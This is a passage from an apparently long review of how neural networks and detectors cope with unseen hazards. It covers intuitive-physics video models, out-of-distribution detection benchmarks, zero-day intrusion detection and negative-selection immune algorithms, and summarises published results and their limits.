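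However, the researchers measured imitation rather than harm. The table doesn't show how often the drone entered a forbidden cube, and a student may depart from its teacher's path without hitting anything. The language model's score has a similar weakness because the warnings are free text, and a sensible warning in different words would count as an error. This may inflate the figures for the safe teacher. The student was also very small by the standards of 2026, and a larger model might infer the rules more easily.

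The result is discouraging because the test was so mild. Only the tasks changed, and the hazards were familiar throughout. The cubes stayed in the same places, the gusts had the same maximum strength, and the same seven rules applied to every customer record. The drone's network didn't receive the positions of the cubes as input and had to infer them from the routes its teacher took.

The difficulty may not be inherent in safety. A Lipschitz constant depends on how the tasks are described and how the distance between them is measured, much as the simplicity of a rule depends on the language used to express it. Slutzky and colleagues suggest learning descriptions that simplify the relation between a task and its safe execution. Another option is to separate safety from the task, as Grbic and Risi did. "Don't move into a hazardous zone" is the same rule whether the agent is pressing buttons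 or pushing a box, so an instinct network needn't learn a new safe route for every task. Slutzky and colleagues did not test such a design, and it would help less where the safe action depends heavily on the task.

Some evidence for separation comes from a simulator of diabetes treatment. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested eight algorithms designed to respect safety limits, across three types of diabetes and three age groups. Policies that stayed within the limits in training often broke them with new simulated patients. They then added a *shield*, a filter that uses a learned model of the patient's glucose to predict the effects of an action and block unsafe ones. For two of the stronger algorithms, the shield increased the time patients' blood glucose stayed in the target range by 13–14%. Dangerous glucose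 levels were again a known hazard, and only the patients were new. The shield also relies on learned predictions, so both it and the policy could fail with a patient who responds to insulin in an unfamiliar way.

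## Experiments that vary architecture and training data

When a policy and its shield both fail with an unusual patient, the fault may lie in the design of the networks or in the data they learned from. Researchers can separate the two by training networks of different designs on the same data, or networks of the same design on different data, and then testing them on cases outside the training distribution. If only the design changed, a consistent difference in the results comes from innate structure.

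Few of these experiments include a hazard. Most use small pictures or short videos of rolling balls, so they can't show how often a system would avoid harm, but they can test basic abilities that foreseeing danger depends on. If a ball rolls behind a parked van and a child runs after it, a self-driving car has to treat both as still there while its cameras can't see them. The experiments can show whether designers need to build in that expectation or whether a network can learn it from video.

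### Testing for intuitive physics

*Intuitive physics* is everyday knowledge of how objects behave, for example that they continue to exist when hidden, don't pass through each other and fall when unsupported. LeCun hopes machines will predict new hazards from a learned model of the world, which would require at least this knowledge.

Infants can't answer questions about physics, so developmental psychologists use the *violation-of-expectation* test. They show an infant two nearly identical events, one possible and one impossible, and time how long the infant looks at each. By two and a half months, infants look longer when an object disappears behind one screen and emerges from another without crossing the gap between them, according to research that Piloto, Weinstein and colleagues (2022) cite in *Intuitive physics learning in a deep-learning model inspired by developmental psychology*.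 Psychologists usually interpret the longer look as surprise.

For a network that predicts video, researchers replace looking time with prediction error. The network gets a pair of videos right if its error is larger for the impossible one, so guessing gives 50%. The videos show nothing harmful, so this tests only novelty detection. The impossible events are very novel, since no ordinary footage shows a solid ball passing through a brick.

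### Building in objects

Piloto and colleagues at DeepMind compared two designs trained on the same 300,000 simulated videos. Their model, PLATO, represents each object in a scene separately and predicts what it will do next from its history and its interactions with the other objects. The "flat" alternative represents the whole scene with a single code of the same total size, and its predictor has about four million more adjustable weights. The training videos showed objects rolling, falling and colliding, but never the particular events in the tests.

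| Property tested | PLATO | Flat network |
|---|---|---|
| Objects move along continuous paths | 89% | 71% |
| Objects change direction only as inertia allows | 73% | 69% |
| Objects persist when hidden | 68% | 51% |
| Objects are solid | 72% | 50% |
| Objects keep their shape and other features | 66% | 49% |

PLATO also did well on videos from another research group, which included unfamiliar objects, such as rabbits and bowling pins, and unfamiliar movements. It scored between 77% and 97% on three kinds of test, with no further training.

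This is good evidence that a built-in division into objects helps, but some of PLATO's advantage may come from labels that a camera doesn't provide. The simulator's labels identified which pixels belonged to each object and matched each object from one frame to the next. These labels weren't enough by themselves, because PLATO showed no sign of intuitive physics before its predictor was trained. With them, the predictor needed only 28 hours of video to do well.

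Piloto and colleagues also mention informally that the gap between the two designs was considerably smaller in early trials, where the training videos were much more like the tests. If that holds generally, innate structure matters most when a new situation, such as an unseen hazard, is very different from anything in training.

### Learning physics without built-in objects

PLATO belongs to a family of models with special machinery for objects. *Tracking Is Not Permanence* (2026) lists several others, including ADEPT, which keeps track of hidden objects by construction. Meta's V-JEPA has no such machinery. It is a general-purpose video network, and it learns by filling in missing parts of ordinary videos:

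1. The training program hides large blocks of a video.
2. An encoder turns the visible part into a *representation*, a set of numbers that describes it.
3. A predictor estimates the representation of the hidden part.
4. A second encoder, whose weights are a running average of the first encoder's, processes the full video and supplies the correct answer.
5. Training adjusts the first encoder and the predictor to reduce the difference.

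Because V-JEPA predicts representations rather than pixels, it can leave out details that nobody could predict, such as the exact flicker of leaves.

To measure surprise, researchers give the trained network the first few frames of a clip, have it predict the representation of the rest, and average the absolute differences between the predicted and actual values. If it predicts 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4 and the actual values are 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, the surprise is (0.1 + 0.8 + 0)/3 = 0.3. They repeat this along the whole video and average the results.

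Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, tested V-JEPA on three sets of paired videos that it had not trained on. It scored 98% on IntPhys, which has simple simulated scenes; 66% on GRASP, which is also simulated but covers more properties; and 62% on InfLevel-lab, which has real footage. Untrained copies of the network scored near chance, as did VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, and two language models that accept video, Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

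Scores varied widely between properties. Smaller V-JEPA models did clearly better than untrained networks at detecting when objects vanished or changed shape, but not on solidity and collisions, the properties closest to a traffic accident. Garrido and colleagues suggest that interactions between objects may be too rare in the training videos, or that the network receives too few frames per second to follow them.

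The researchers then changed the training one element at a time:

- *Type of video.* V-JEPA did best after training on online tutorials, less well with clips of activities such as basketball, and barely better than chance with close-ups of simple hand movements. The tutorials amounted to 15 years of video, compared with three months for the other two sets combined.
- *Amount of video.* Even 128 hours of tutorials, less than a week, gave over 70% on every IntPhys property. The network watched those hours repeatedly, until it had processed the equivalent of 30 years.
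- *Size.* A network with 115 million weights still scored over 85%.
- *Hiding method.* Hiding random patches instead of large blocks cost only about five points.

Garrido and colleagues conclude that intuitive physics does not require hardwired *core knowledge*, the innate systems for representing objects, space and number that some psychologists attribute to infants. LeCun is one of the paper's authors, and the result supports his side of the debate with Marcus. Untrained networks scored near chance, which is strong evidence that the ability came from learning.

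V-JEPA still has some built-in structure, because its designers decided that it should predict representations. Garrido and colleagues consider this choice the key to its success, but their evidence for that is weaker because VideoMAEv2, the main comparison, had trained on different videos. They also chose how many frames each network saw before predicting, using whichever number gave the best score for each property. This helps to show the best a network can do, but a car's network couldn't be adjusted this way on the road, because nobody can tell in advance which law of physics is about to matter.

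### A harder test

In June 2025, a Meta team that included some of the same researchers released *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025), a more realistic set of 1,416 videos with detailed scenery, moving cameras and objects that stay out of sight for longer. The clips come in groups of four. In one group, a ball rolls down a path that either is clear or has a brick in the way. The ball can roll straight on only if the path is clear, and can change course only if the brick is there. A network therefore can't succeed by always treating one type of motion as impossible.

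| Model | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98% | 54% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87% | 58% |
| Cosmos-4B | 85% | 49% |
| VideoMAEv2 | 59% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56% | 56% |
| People | – | 96% |

These are each model's best results from about a dozen attempts with different settings. V-JEPA's near-perfect score on the old test evidently depended on simple scenes and short disappearances. The new test is closer to what a car's cameras see, although all the clips are simulated and the language models are no longer current.

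The table also weakens the case for predicting representations. Cosmos, which Bordes and colleagues class as a pixel predictor because it works with compressed images meant for generating video, scored 85% on the original IntPhys. It is much larger than V-JEPA, so size may compensate for a less suitable design. Yuan (2026), in *LikePhys*, found a similar pattern among video generators. Larger ones performed better on physics, although complex and chaotic motion remained difficult.

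### The dispute over visual data

The videos used to train Meta's networks differ from what infants see. To reduce this difference, Su, LeGris and colleagues, in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (December 2025), trained a V-JEPA model on SAYCam, 472 hours of recordings from head-mounted cameras worn by three children between the ages of 6 and 32 months. The model scored 50% on IntPhys 2, which is chance level. A V-JEPA model trained on 128 hours of tutorials scored 54%, a VideoMAE model trained on SAYCam scored 53%, and V-JEPA 2, trained on over 1.7 million hours of video, scored 52%.

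Su and colleagues conclude that changing the amount and type of video may not be enough. They suspect that children also learn physics by moving and handling things, and recommend adding data about actions. The "may" in the title is appropriate, because when every model scores close to chance, the test can't show which training data is better. V-JEPA 2's score also depends on the settings, since Bordes and colleagues obtained 58% with different ones.

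The SAYCam model also had little training. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, worked out from the saved model that it had processed about 260 hours of clips in total, less than one pass through the recordings. Garrido and colleagues' 128-hour model had processed 30 years' worth. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about what a network could learn from a child's view with longer training.

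*Time-JEPA* (2026) tests the idea more directly by adding time series of physical measurements to V-JEPA's training. On 2,048 pairs of GRASP videos, the original V-JEPA scored 50.7%, a version with extra training on video alone scored 55.6%, and one that also had the measurements scored 57.8%. More than two-thirds of the improvement came from the additional video rather than the measurements, and neither version scored far above chance.

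### Whether surprise could serve as an alarm

A network that passes a paired test may still be useless as a warning system, because a car never encounters the possible version of an event beside the impossible one. The system would need to sound an alarm whenever its prediction error, or surprise, exceeded a fixed threshold. In Garrido and colleagues' results, average surprise on IntPhys was about 0.57 for impossible videos that broke object permanence and 0.56 for the matching possible ones, and scores within each group typically varied by more than that difference. Scoring each video by its most surprising moment instead of its average separated the groups better.

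Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, set such a threshold for V-JEPA 2. They simulated a ball dropping towards either a solid platform or an opening, and made it either stop at platform height or keep falling. The ball should stop on the platform and fall through the opening, so each setting had one possible and one impossible outcome. In both settings, V-JEPA 2's average prediction error was higher when the ball stopped. Its error therefore depended on how the ball moved, regardless of whether the movement was possible.

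With a threshold set on separate calibration scenes, the alarm flagged about 69% of the possible clips, including every one in which a ball came to rest on a solid platform. Overall accuracy, with possible and impossible clips weighted equally, was 53.9%. Accuracy was 80.7% when the ball was over an opening, so a test using only that setting would have made the alarm look fairly good.

Changes unrelated to physics also affect prediction error. *LeWorldModel* (2026) reports that a small predictive network had consistently higher prediction error when an object jumped to a random place. Hristov and colleagues tested three networks of this type, including LeWorldModel, and found that a change of colour also raised the error. In V-JEPA models, replacing a video with a single frozen frame usually increased the error, while tinting the whole video lowered it.

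Xu and Cai found another weakness by marking the patches that showed each violation and comparing the error there with the error over the whole picture. For an early version of a V-JEPA model trained on infant head-camera video, the two measures gave different answers on 43 of 150 pairs. In 19 of those, the error over the whole picture gave the right answer but the error at the violation gave the wrong one, so a good score can come from an irrelevant part of the scene. In other pairs, the error at the violation gave the right answer, but averaging over the whole picture hid it.

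A network may still contain information that its prediction error doesn't reveal. Researchers can look for it with a *probe*, a small classifier trained on the network's representations. Hristov and colleagues' probe separated possible from impossible events in IntPhys 2 with 58% accuracy for V-JEPA 2, compared with 49% for a pixel-predicting network. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reports accuracies of 55–68% for several video generators and encoders. These accuracies are modest, and a probe needs labelled examples of the events it should detect, which designers don't have for truly new hazards.

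### Changing the preference for simple rules

Video experiments usually compare whole systems that differ in several ways. Changing one small part of a network is more precise. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) changed the *activation function*, which converts the weighted sum of a unit's inputs into its output. The usual choice, ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Earlier research had identified ReLU as a main source of networks' bias towards simple rules.

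Teney and colleagues let the activation function take almost any shape by joining about 50 adjustable points with straight lines. An inner loop trained a network while the function stayed fixed. An outer loop then adjusted the function to improve results on data the network had not trained on, and restarted training with new random weights. In effect, the outer loop learned a piece of innate structure that later networks started with.

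For classifying images, the search gained almost nothing. Starting from ReLU, it arrived at a smooth curve much like GeLU, which engineers already use widely. The usual bias did worse in four other areas:

- *Predicting numbers.* Networks that had to output a digit's value, instead of choosing among ten labels, did better with irregular activation functions.
- *Tables of data.* On 16 real data sets, ordinary networks generally did worse than decision trees, which divide data by sharp cut-offs. Learned functions closed the gap, though simple rules were still best for some of the tables.
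- *Arithmetic patterns.* In tasks such as adding numbers on a clock with 27 hours, networks learned about ten times faster. A single function shared by 22 such tasks raised average accuracy from 20% to 62%.
- *Shortcuts.* Learned functions could shift a network's attention from an easy clue to a harder one.

The first three areas involve rules that change abruptly or repeat, where a small change in the input can require a different answer. Teney and colleagues note that this is rare in images, since similar pictures usually have the same label. A live cable that looks like a seam of tar is an exception. The bias that works best for ordinary pictures may therefore work poorly for some hazards, although the study did not test this.

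The shortcut experiment is the closest to an unseen hazard. Each image combined a handwritten digit with a photograph, and in training both indicated the correct answer. With ReLU, the network relied on the digit and did no better than chance when only the photograph was informative. An activation function tuned for photographs made the network use the photograph much more. But tuning it required validation images in which the digit was misleading, so a designer who doesn't already know which clue will fail has no way to choose the function. With enough training, the networks also gradually returned to relying mainly on the digit, the simpler clue.

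### Passing a network through a small genome

Zador's idea that a small genome favours wiring rules that generalise well suggests a way to find useful innate structure without choosing it by hand. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, including Zador, tested this in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024). They used a large network to perform a task and a small one, the "genome", to generate the large network's weights.

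Every unit in the large network has a label made of ones and zeros. The small network takes the labels of two units and outputs the strength of the connection between them. The researchers trained the large network briefly, trained the small one to reproduce the resulting weights, and used its imperfect copy of those weights as the large network's next starting point. They repeated this cycle 500 times for the simplest task, recognising handwritten digits.

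The large network had 636,010 adjustable numbers and the genome had 1,973, or 322 times fewer. A network built from this genome recognised 94% of new digits before any training of its own, compared with 10% for a randomly connected network and 98% for a fully trained one. With a genome 1,038 times smaller than the network, accuracy before training was still 79%. On small colour photographs of ten kinds of object, with a genome 92 times smaller than the network, accuracy before training was 76%, compared with 89% after full training.

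Only the final network was untrained, since its genome came from many rounds of training on the same task. The new digits also came from the same distribution as the training digits, and the high compression was possible partly because digits are easy to recognise. In *Complex computation from developmental priors*, Barabási, Beynon and colleagues (2023) used different wiring rules, in which the genes that two neurons express determine their connection. They reached over 80% accuracy on the same digits with about 4,000 times fewer parameters than the full network. However, an encoding built on random patterns, with no biological basis, needed about as few.

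The more important question is whether a compressed network copes better with something new. Shuvaev and colleagues' results were mixed:

| Inherited from | New task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | Pictures of clothing | Slightly slower learning than from random weights |
| Photographs, all layers | House numbers | As fast as copying every weight directly |
| Photographs, first layer only | House numbers | 50% accuracy after 3.2 passes through the data, against 4.8 with direct copying |
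| Photographs, last two layers only | House numbers | Slower learning than from random weights |

The early layers of an image network respond to general features such as edges, and compression seems to have preserved these well. The last layers are specific to the old task, and inheriting them does harm, so a genome that captures the wrong regularities can leave a learner worse off than having no genome. The leopard frog tadpoles' defences similarly suited only some predators.

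The researchers also compressed a network that controls a simulated cheetah. Without compression, the cheetah often found odd ways to move forward, such as sliding on its back. With a genome 4.9 times smaller than the network, it ran normally from the first attempt. When the researchers increased gravity by 50%, the compressed version adapted much faster than the uncompressed one, whose odd movements no longer worked. But the compressed version also did poorly at first and needed several hundred attempts to improve, far more than a system would get with most real hazards.

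## Anomaly detectors in image tests and computer security

A system with no time to adapt to a new hazard may still avoid harm if it notices that something is unfamiliar and stops or calls for help. An *anomaly detector* is a program that flags unfamiliar inputs. Many detectors for images work on top of an already trained network. They give each input *x* a familiarity score *s*(*x*), accept the input if the score reaches a threshold, and flag it otherwise. As Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) explain in *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection*, designers typically choose a threshold that accepts a high share of familiar inputs, such as 95%. The false alarm rate is then 5%, but the threshold doesn't guarantee how many unfamiliar inputs the detector will catch.

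### Three ways to score familiarity

The simplest score is the classifier's own confidence. A network that sorts images into classes outputs a number *z*ₖ for each class *k*, and the *softmax* formula converts these numbers into probabilities that add up to 1. The score is the largest probability:

*s*(*x*) = maxₖ exp(*z*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

If the outputs for moose, deer and dog are 4, 1 and 0, the score is 54.6/58.3, or 0.94. If they are 1.2, 1.0 and 0.8, it is 0.40. The score can identify an image as unfamiliar only if no known class has an output well above the others. A kangaroo that looks a lot like a deer, and nothing like a moose or a dog, will get a high score and be classed as familiar.

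Other detectors measure distance. They use the image's *features*, *φ*(*x*), which are numbers that a late layer of the network computes. The *Mahalanobis distance* compares these with the average features *μ*ₖ of each known class and allows for how much the features normally vary, which a matrix Σ records:

*s*(*x*) = −minₖ (*φ*(*x*) − *μ*ₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*φ*(*x*) − *μ*ₖ)

With a single feature, the score is minus the squared difference from the nearest class average, divided by the variance. An image 3 units from that average scores −1 if the feature's standard deviation is 3, and −36 if it is 0.5. The formula assumes that each known class forms one cloud of points, that all the clouds have the same shape, and that unfamiliar images fall outside them.

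A third kind of detector uses a *density model*, which learns from unlabelled familiar images how probable any given image is:

*s*(*x*) = log *p*(*x*)

Some of these models calculate *p*(*x*) by multiplying together the probability of each pixel, given the pixels before it. The assumption is that familiar images have a higher density than unfamiliar ones.

That assumption can be badly wrong. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained several types of density model on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of things such as dogs, trucks and horses. The models assigned higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers than to pictures of dogs and trucks. According to *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021), this happens particularly when the unfamiliar images are simpler than the training images.

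A detector that scores inputs by probability can mistake an unfamiliar input for a familiar one. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. The most likely sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, which is about 10⁷⁰ times as likely as any particular sequence with 600 heads. Nobody will ever toss 1,000 heads in a row, because so many more sequences have about 600, but the detector would accept that sequence as familiar. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, propose that density models fail for this reason, and suggest checking whether an input's likelihood is typical of familiar data, not just high. Their test caught the unfamiliar images in several of the difficult cases, but it would still pass any unfamiliar image that happened to have a typical likelihood.

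### Results on image benchmarks

Image benchmarks pair a familiar collection, usually the 1,000-class ImageNet-1k, with unfamiliar ones. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) uses near-OOD and far-OOD collections, an "extreme" group that includes handwritten digits, and a synthetic group that imitates problems such as sensor failures.

Researchers usually report the share of unfamiliar images that a detector accepts when it is set to accept 95% of familiar ones. They call this the false positive rate because they count familiar images as positives, but for safety purposes it is a miss rate. The figures below come from *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026). Its detector uses CLIP, a network pretrained on images with captions, to compare each image with the names of the familiar classes and with a list of other names.

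| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | Type | Unfamiliar images missed | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k | NINCO, objects from other classes | Near | 60.9% | 84.2% |
| ImageNet-1k | Textures | Far | 18.2% | 96.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, other small photographs | Near | 37.3% | 91.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | MNIST, handwritten digits | Far | 0.0% | 100% |

Detecting digits among photographs of animals and vehicles is therefore a solved problem, but an easy one. An object counts as "unfamiliar" here merely because it is missing from the list of classes, and CLIP has probably processed many captioned pictures of such objects in pretraining.

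The hardest current test uses images that people had mistaken for members of familiar classes. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) searched ImageNet's validation images for labelling errors and found 655 that belong to none of the 1,000 classes. One shows a Denison barb, a small striped fish, labelled "electric ray". Every combination of classifier and detector missed at least 51% of these images. Among classifiers trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet labels, each paired with the best of 21 detectors, the miss rate ranged from 64.4% for DINOv3-7B, a very large pretrained network, to 80.2% for the much older ResNet50. These rates are unusually high because every image had fooled a person, and more than half show a close relative of the labelled class. But a hazard that closely resembles something harmless would be just as hard to detect.

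Pretraining helps, though later training can undo some of the benefit. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that the features of DINOv2, an earlier network in the same family, beat previous detectors without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning it on ImageNet lowered its performance on three of the four collections of unfamiliar images. A network that specialises in 1,000 classes may discard information that would have helped it detect a new class.

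Good results on everyday photographs often don't carry over to other fields. Krumpl and colleagues point to benchmarks of medical and industrial images on which many leading detectors do much worse. In their tests, early network layers worked best for some medical images, middle layers for others, and late layers for ImageNet. The best layer differed even between two near-OOD collections tested against the same familiar images. Their method avoids choosing a layer by combining features from all depths, and they report that it achieved the best average AUC across the three fields with a single configuration.

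### The question the detectors answer

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that better scores won't solve the underlying problem, which is that the scores don't measure the probability that an image comes from a different source. Confidence measures doubt about which known label applies, and distance measures how unusual an image's features are. A classifier of cats and dogs can be confident about an aeroplane if the aeroplane happens to have a feature that separates cats from dogs.

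Their experiments support this. On 14 networks, confidence scores and close variants missed more than 60% of unfamiliar images on average. Familiar photographs with several objects produced high uncertainty, because more than one label was correct, while pictures of striped textures produced no more uncertainty than familiar images. In a test of distance, the researchers trained a small network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. Its AUC was 0.537, barely better than guessing, because its training had not required the features that separate dogs from cats.

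A density detector flags readings that are rare among familiar inputs, even when they are rarer still among unfamiliar ones. Suppose the detector measures one number, which is normally distributed around 0 for familiar inputs and around 2 for unfamiliar ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The density for unfamiliar inputs divided by the density for familiar ones is then exp(2*x* − 2). A reading of −3 is very rare among familiar inputs, so the detector flags it, but it is about 3,000 times rarer among unfamiliar ones. A reading of 1.5 is fairly ordinary for a familiar input, although it is 2.7 times as common among unfamiliar ones. The correct decision depends on both densities, but the designer has data only for familiar inputs.

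One remedy is to train the network with an extra class for "anything else". Li and colleagues tried this with keyboards and porcupines as the familiar classes, and cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class, but it failed on hamsters and mice, which were closer to the familiar classes. The remedy worked when the new object resembled the examples used to train the extra class.

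To estimate the best possible result, Li and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on features from familiar and unfamiliar images, using labels no real detector would have. Even with a very large version of DINOv2, it fell more than five points short of a perfect AUC on a near-OOD test. They call this shortfall irreducible, which is too strong because their classifier was linear and used only one layer, and other layers may contain the missing information. Choosing which features to use was a bigger practical problem. Keeping only the most useful ones improved distance-based detection by over 10 points on average, but the best features for one unfamiliar collection made detection of others worse.

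### What security software has built in

Computer security is a natural place to study unseen hazards, because attackers have good reason to invent them. *Immune System Approaches to Intrusion Detection* (Kim, Bentley and colleagues, 2008) describes two main ways to detect an intrusion. *Signature detection*, also called misuse detection, searches for patterns from known attacks. *Anomaly detection* compares activity with a profile of what is normal. A third approach, *specification detection*, checks activity against written rules for what a program or user may do. For example, a rule might forbid a web server from changing the list of passwords, regardless of how an attacker got in. One design in the review includes such a detector, which looks for violations of a security policy.

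| Approach | What people build in | What the system learns | When it catches a new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | Patterns of known attacks | Usually nothing | Only if the attack reuses a known pattern |
| Specification | Rules for permitted behaviour | Usually nothing | If the attack breaks a rule |
| Anomaly | What to measure, and how unusual is too unusual | A profile of normal activity | If the attack looks unusual |

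Signature detectors raise few false alarms, which is why most commercial products used them when Kim and colleagues wrote. Anomaly detectors raise many false alarms because legitimate network use keeps changing. Kim and colleagues liken signatures to the innate immune system and anomaly detection to the adaptive one. But innate knowledge can also cover new attacks if it describes what must not happen instead of what past attackers did. Such rules are difficult to write for every program, and an attacker who steals a password may not break any of them.

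### Tests with unseen attacks

Hiding a whole family of attacks during training is the clearest test. Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, ran this test on a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017, a standard network traffic dataset. The data describe each connection with 82 numbers, such as packet sizes and timings. Zaro trained four detectors on the same traffic: a random forest, which averages many decision trees; XGBoost, which builds trees one after another to correct earlier errors; a convolutional network; and a transformer, the type of network behind language models. With thresholds set for a 1% false alarm rate, all four caught at least 99.9% of attacks from families included in training. Zaro then retrained them six times, leaving out one family each time.

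| Family left out | Random forest | XGBoost | Convolutional network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | 99% | 98% | 4% | 4% |
| Distributed denial of service | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Port scans | 48% | 10% | 6% | 7% |
| Password guessing | 57% | 4% | 0% | 2% |
| Botnets | 94% | 21% | 29% | 18% |
| Web attacks | 59% | 9% | 16% | 6% |
| Average | 76% | 40% | 26% | 23% |

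These are new kinds of hazard, and their resemblance to the training attacks probably explains the best result. Denial-of-service attacks overwhelm a server, and distributed ones do so from many machines at once. Every detector trained on ordinary attacks caught the distributed one. But after training on distributed attacks, both neural networks missed almost all the ordinary ones. How similar two attacks look to a human expert is evidently a poor guide to whether a network will treat them as similar.

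All four detectors had the same training data, so the large differences between them come from their design and training procedure. This is unusually clear evidence that inductive bias matters for unseen hazards. The two tree methods also differed greatly from each other, so the results don't show that decision trees are generally safer. Chance also affected the results, since the transformer caught 88% of the unseen botnet traffic in one of five training runs and none in the other four. There were only 32 web attack connections per run, too few to support any conclusion.

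Zaro also tested two anomaly detectors trained only on harmless traffic. They caught 10.5% and 4.6% of attacks on average, fewer than any of the four classifiers, despite AUCs of 0.88 and 0.90. With false alarms limited to 1%, a detector catches an attack only if it ranks the attack as more unusual than 99% of harmless traffic, which is difficult because a lot of harmless traffic is also unusual.

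The problem recurred when the detectors were trained on earlier traffic and tested on later traffic. Average detection of unseen families fell to 70% for the random forest, 37% for XGBoost and 18% for the convolutional network, and false alarms on the later harmless traffic rose to about 1.5%. On a second collection of traffic, again split at random, the three detectors averaged 83%, 71% and 28%. Both collections are public benchmarks, and results on a company's own network could be quite different.

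Splitting data by date matters because a random split lets a detector train on attacks newer than those it is tested on. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) lists this *temporal bias* as one of two errors that invalidate a large fraction of published results. For a fair test, *DRMD* (2025) requires all training samples to be older than the test samples, the test samples to come from the same period, and malware to be as common in the test as in reality.

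Android malware detectors can lose much of their accuracy in such tests. In *Moirae* (2026), one detector trained on apps from 2011 to 2016 was 92% accurate on apps from 2017 but 62% accurate on apps from 2021. The decline is not always steady. On *LAMDA* (2025), a benchmark that covers over a decade of Android malware, scores recovered somewhat after 2018. The loss may also be small over shorter periods. In *AsmRAG* (2026), an established detector's F1 score, which combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct, fell from 0.948 to 0.905 in about 18 months.

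Systems that use language models have held up better. AsmRAG, which retrieves known code that does similar things, lost only 1.7 points over the same period. Moirae, in which AI agents interpret what an app does when it runs, stayed between about 87% and 92% accurate from 2017 to 2021 without training on malware samples. However, the models behind it were almost certainly pretrained on text from after 2021, possibly including reports about the malware in the test. Moirae may therefore break the rule that training data must predate test data. By 2021 it missed about 23% of the malware, partly because some malicious behaviour never started during the test.

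### Copying the immune system

In the 1990s, some researchers tried to copy the body's defences directly. The immune system's T cells start out with random targets, and the body destroys those that react to its own tissue. Any that survive should react only to foreign substances. Forrest, Perelson and colleagues (1994), in *Self-Nonself Discrimination in a Computer*, turned this process, called *negative selection*, into a method for noticing when a virus or anything else has changed a file:

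1. Split the data into short strings of equal length, called "self".
2. Generate random strings of the same length.
3. Discard every random string that matches a self string. Two strings match if they agree in at least *r* neighbouring positions.
4. Keep the remaining strings as detectors, and compare them regularly with the data. A match means that the data have changed.

In one of their examples, the self strings are 1011, 0111, 0011 and 0000, and *r* is 2. The random strings 1000 and 1100 both match 0000, so the program discards them. It keeps 1101 as a detector because it doesn't agree with any self string in two neighbouring positions. If a virus later changes 0000 to 1100, the new string matches the detector in its first three positions, and the program raises an alarm.

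But if the virus changes 0000 to 1000, no valid detector can catch it. The opening pair, 10, also opens the self string 1011, and the other two neighbouring pairs occur in the same places in the self string 0000. Any detector that matched 1000 would also match one of those self strings, so step 3 would have removed it. Researchers call foreign strings made up entirely of such familiar pieces holes.

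The method needs no examples of attacks. Each computer can have its own random set of detectors, so a virus that evades one set may not evade the next. The number of detectors needn't grow with the amount of data. With 32-bit strings and *r* = 8, two random strings match with probability *P* = 0.05, and 46 detectors should catch a random change 90% of the time.

Finding those detectors is the expensive part. If *N* is the number of self strings and *F* is the acceptable probability of missing a change, the number of random candidates needed is

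−ln *F* / [*P*(1 − *P*)ᴺ]

For 8 self strings and a 10% miss rate, the formula gives 69 candidates. For 128 strings, the program needed about 35,000 candidates, and the resulting detectors caught 84% of random changes. For 256 strings, the formula gives about 24 million. A looser or stricter matching rule changes these numbers. Forrest and colleagues recognised that the number of candidates grows exponentially with the number of self strings, and that the method suits data that stay fairly stable.

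*Artificial Immune Systems (2010)* notes that the original negative selection method never updates its definition of normal, which can cause a crippling number of false alarms as network traffic changes. Kim and Bentley tried the method on 20 minutes of traffic with 33 measurements per connection, and it caught under 16% of each attack. They estimated that 80% detection would require 600 million detectors, which would take 1,429 years to generate. Other researchers blamed the matching rule and data encoding rather than negative selection itself. A simpler system with three measurements had shown promising results on seven intrusions. Kim and Bentley replied that their larger number of measurements required the more complex encoding.

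Replacing strings with points in space didn't solve the problem. In this version, each measurement is a dimension with values from 0 to 1, and each detector is a sphere that flags whatever falls inside it. An earlier comparison on data with 41 measurements found a detection rate of only 1–2%. *On the Use of Hyperspheres in Artificial Immune Systems*, by Stibor, Timmis and Eckert, explains the low rate with geometry. The largest circle that fits in a square covers 79% of it, and the largest sphere in a cube fills 52%. In 41 dimensions, the largest sphere fills less than one part in 10²¹ of the box, because nearly all the space is in the corners. Large spheres that extend beyond the box still leave many corners uncovered. The program also estimated its coverage from about five random points, so it stopped after generating 1.4 detectors on average.

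Stibor and colleagues conclude that modelling normal data makes more sense than modelling the vastly larger space of everything else. The previous year, *Is Negative Selection Appropriate for Anomaly Detection?* (Stibor, Mohr and colleagues, 2005) had also found that negative selection needed examples of attacks to become accurate, which removes its main advantage.

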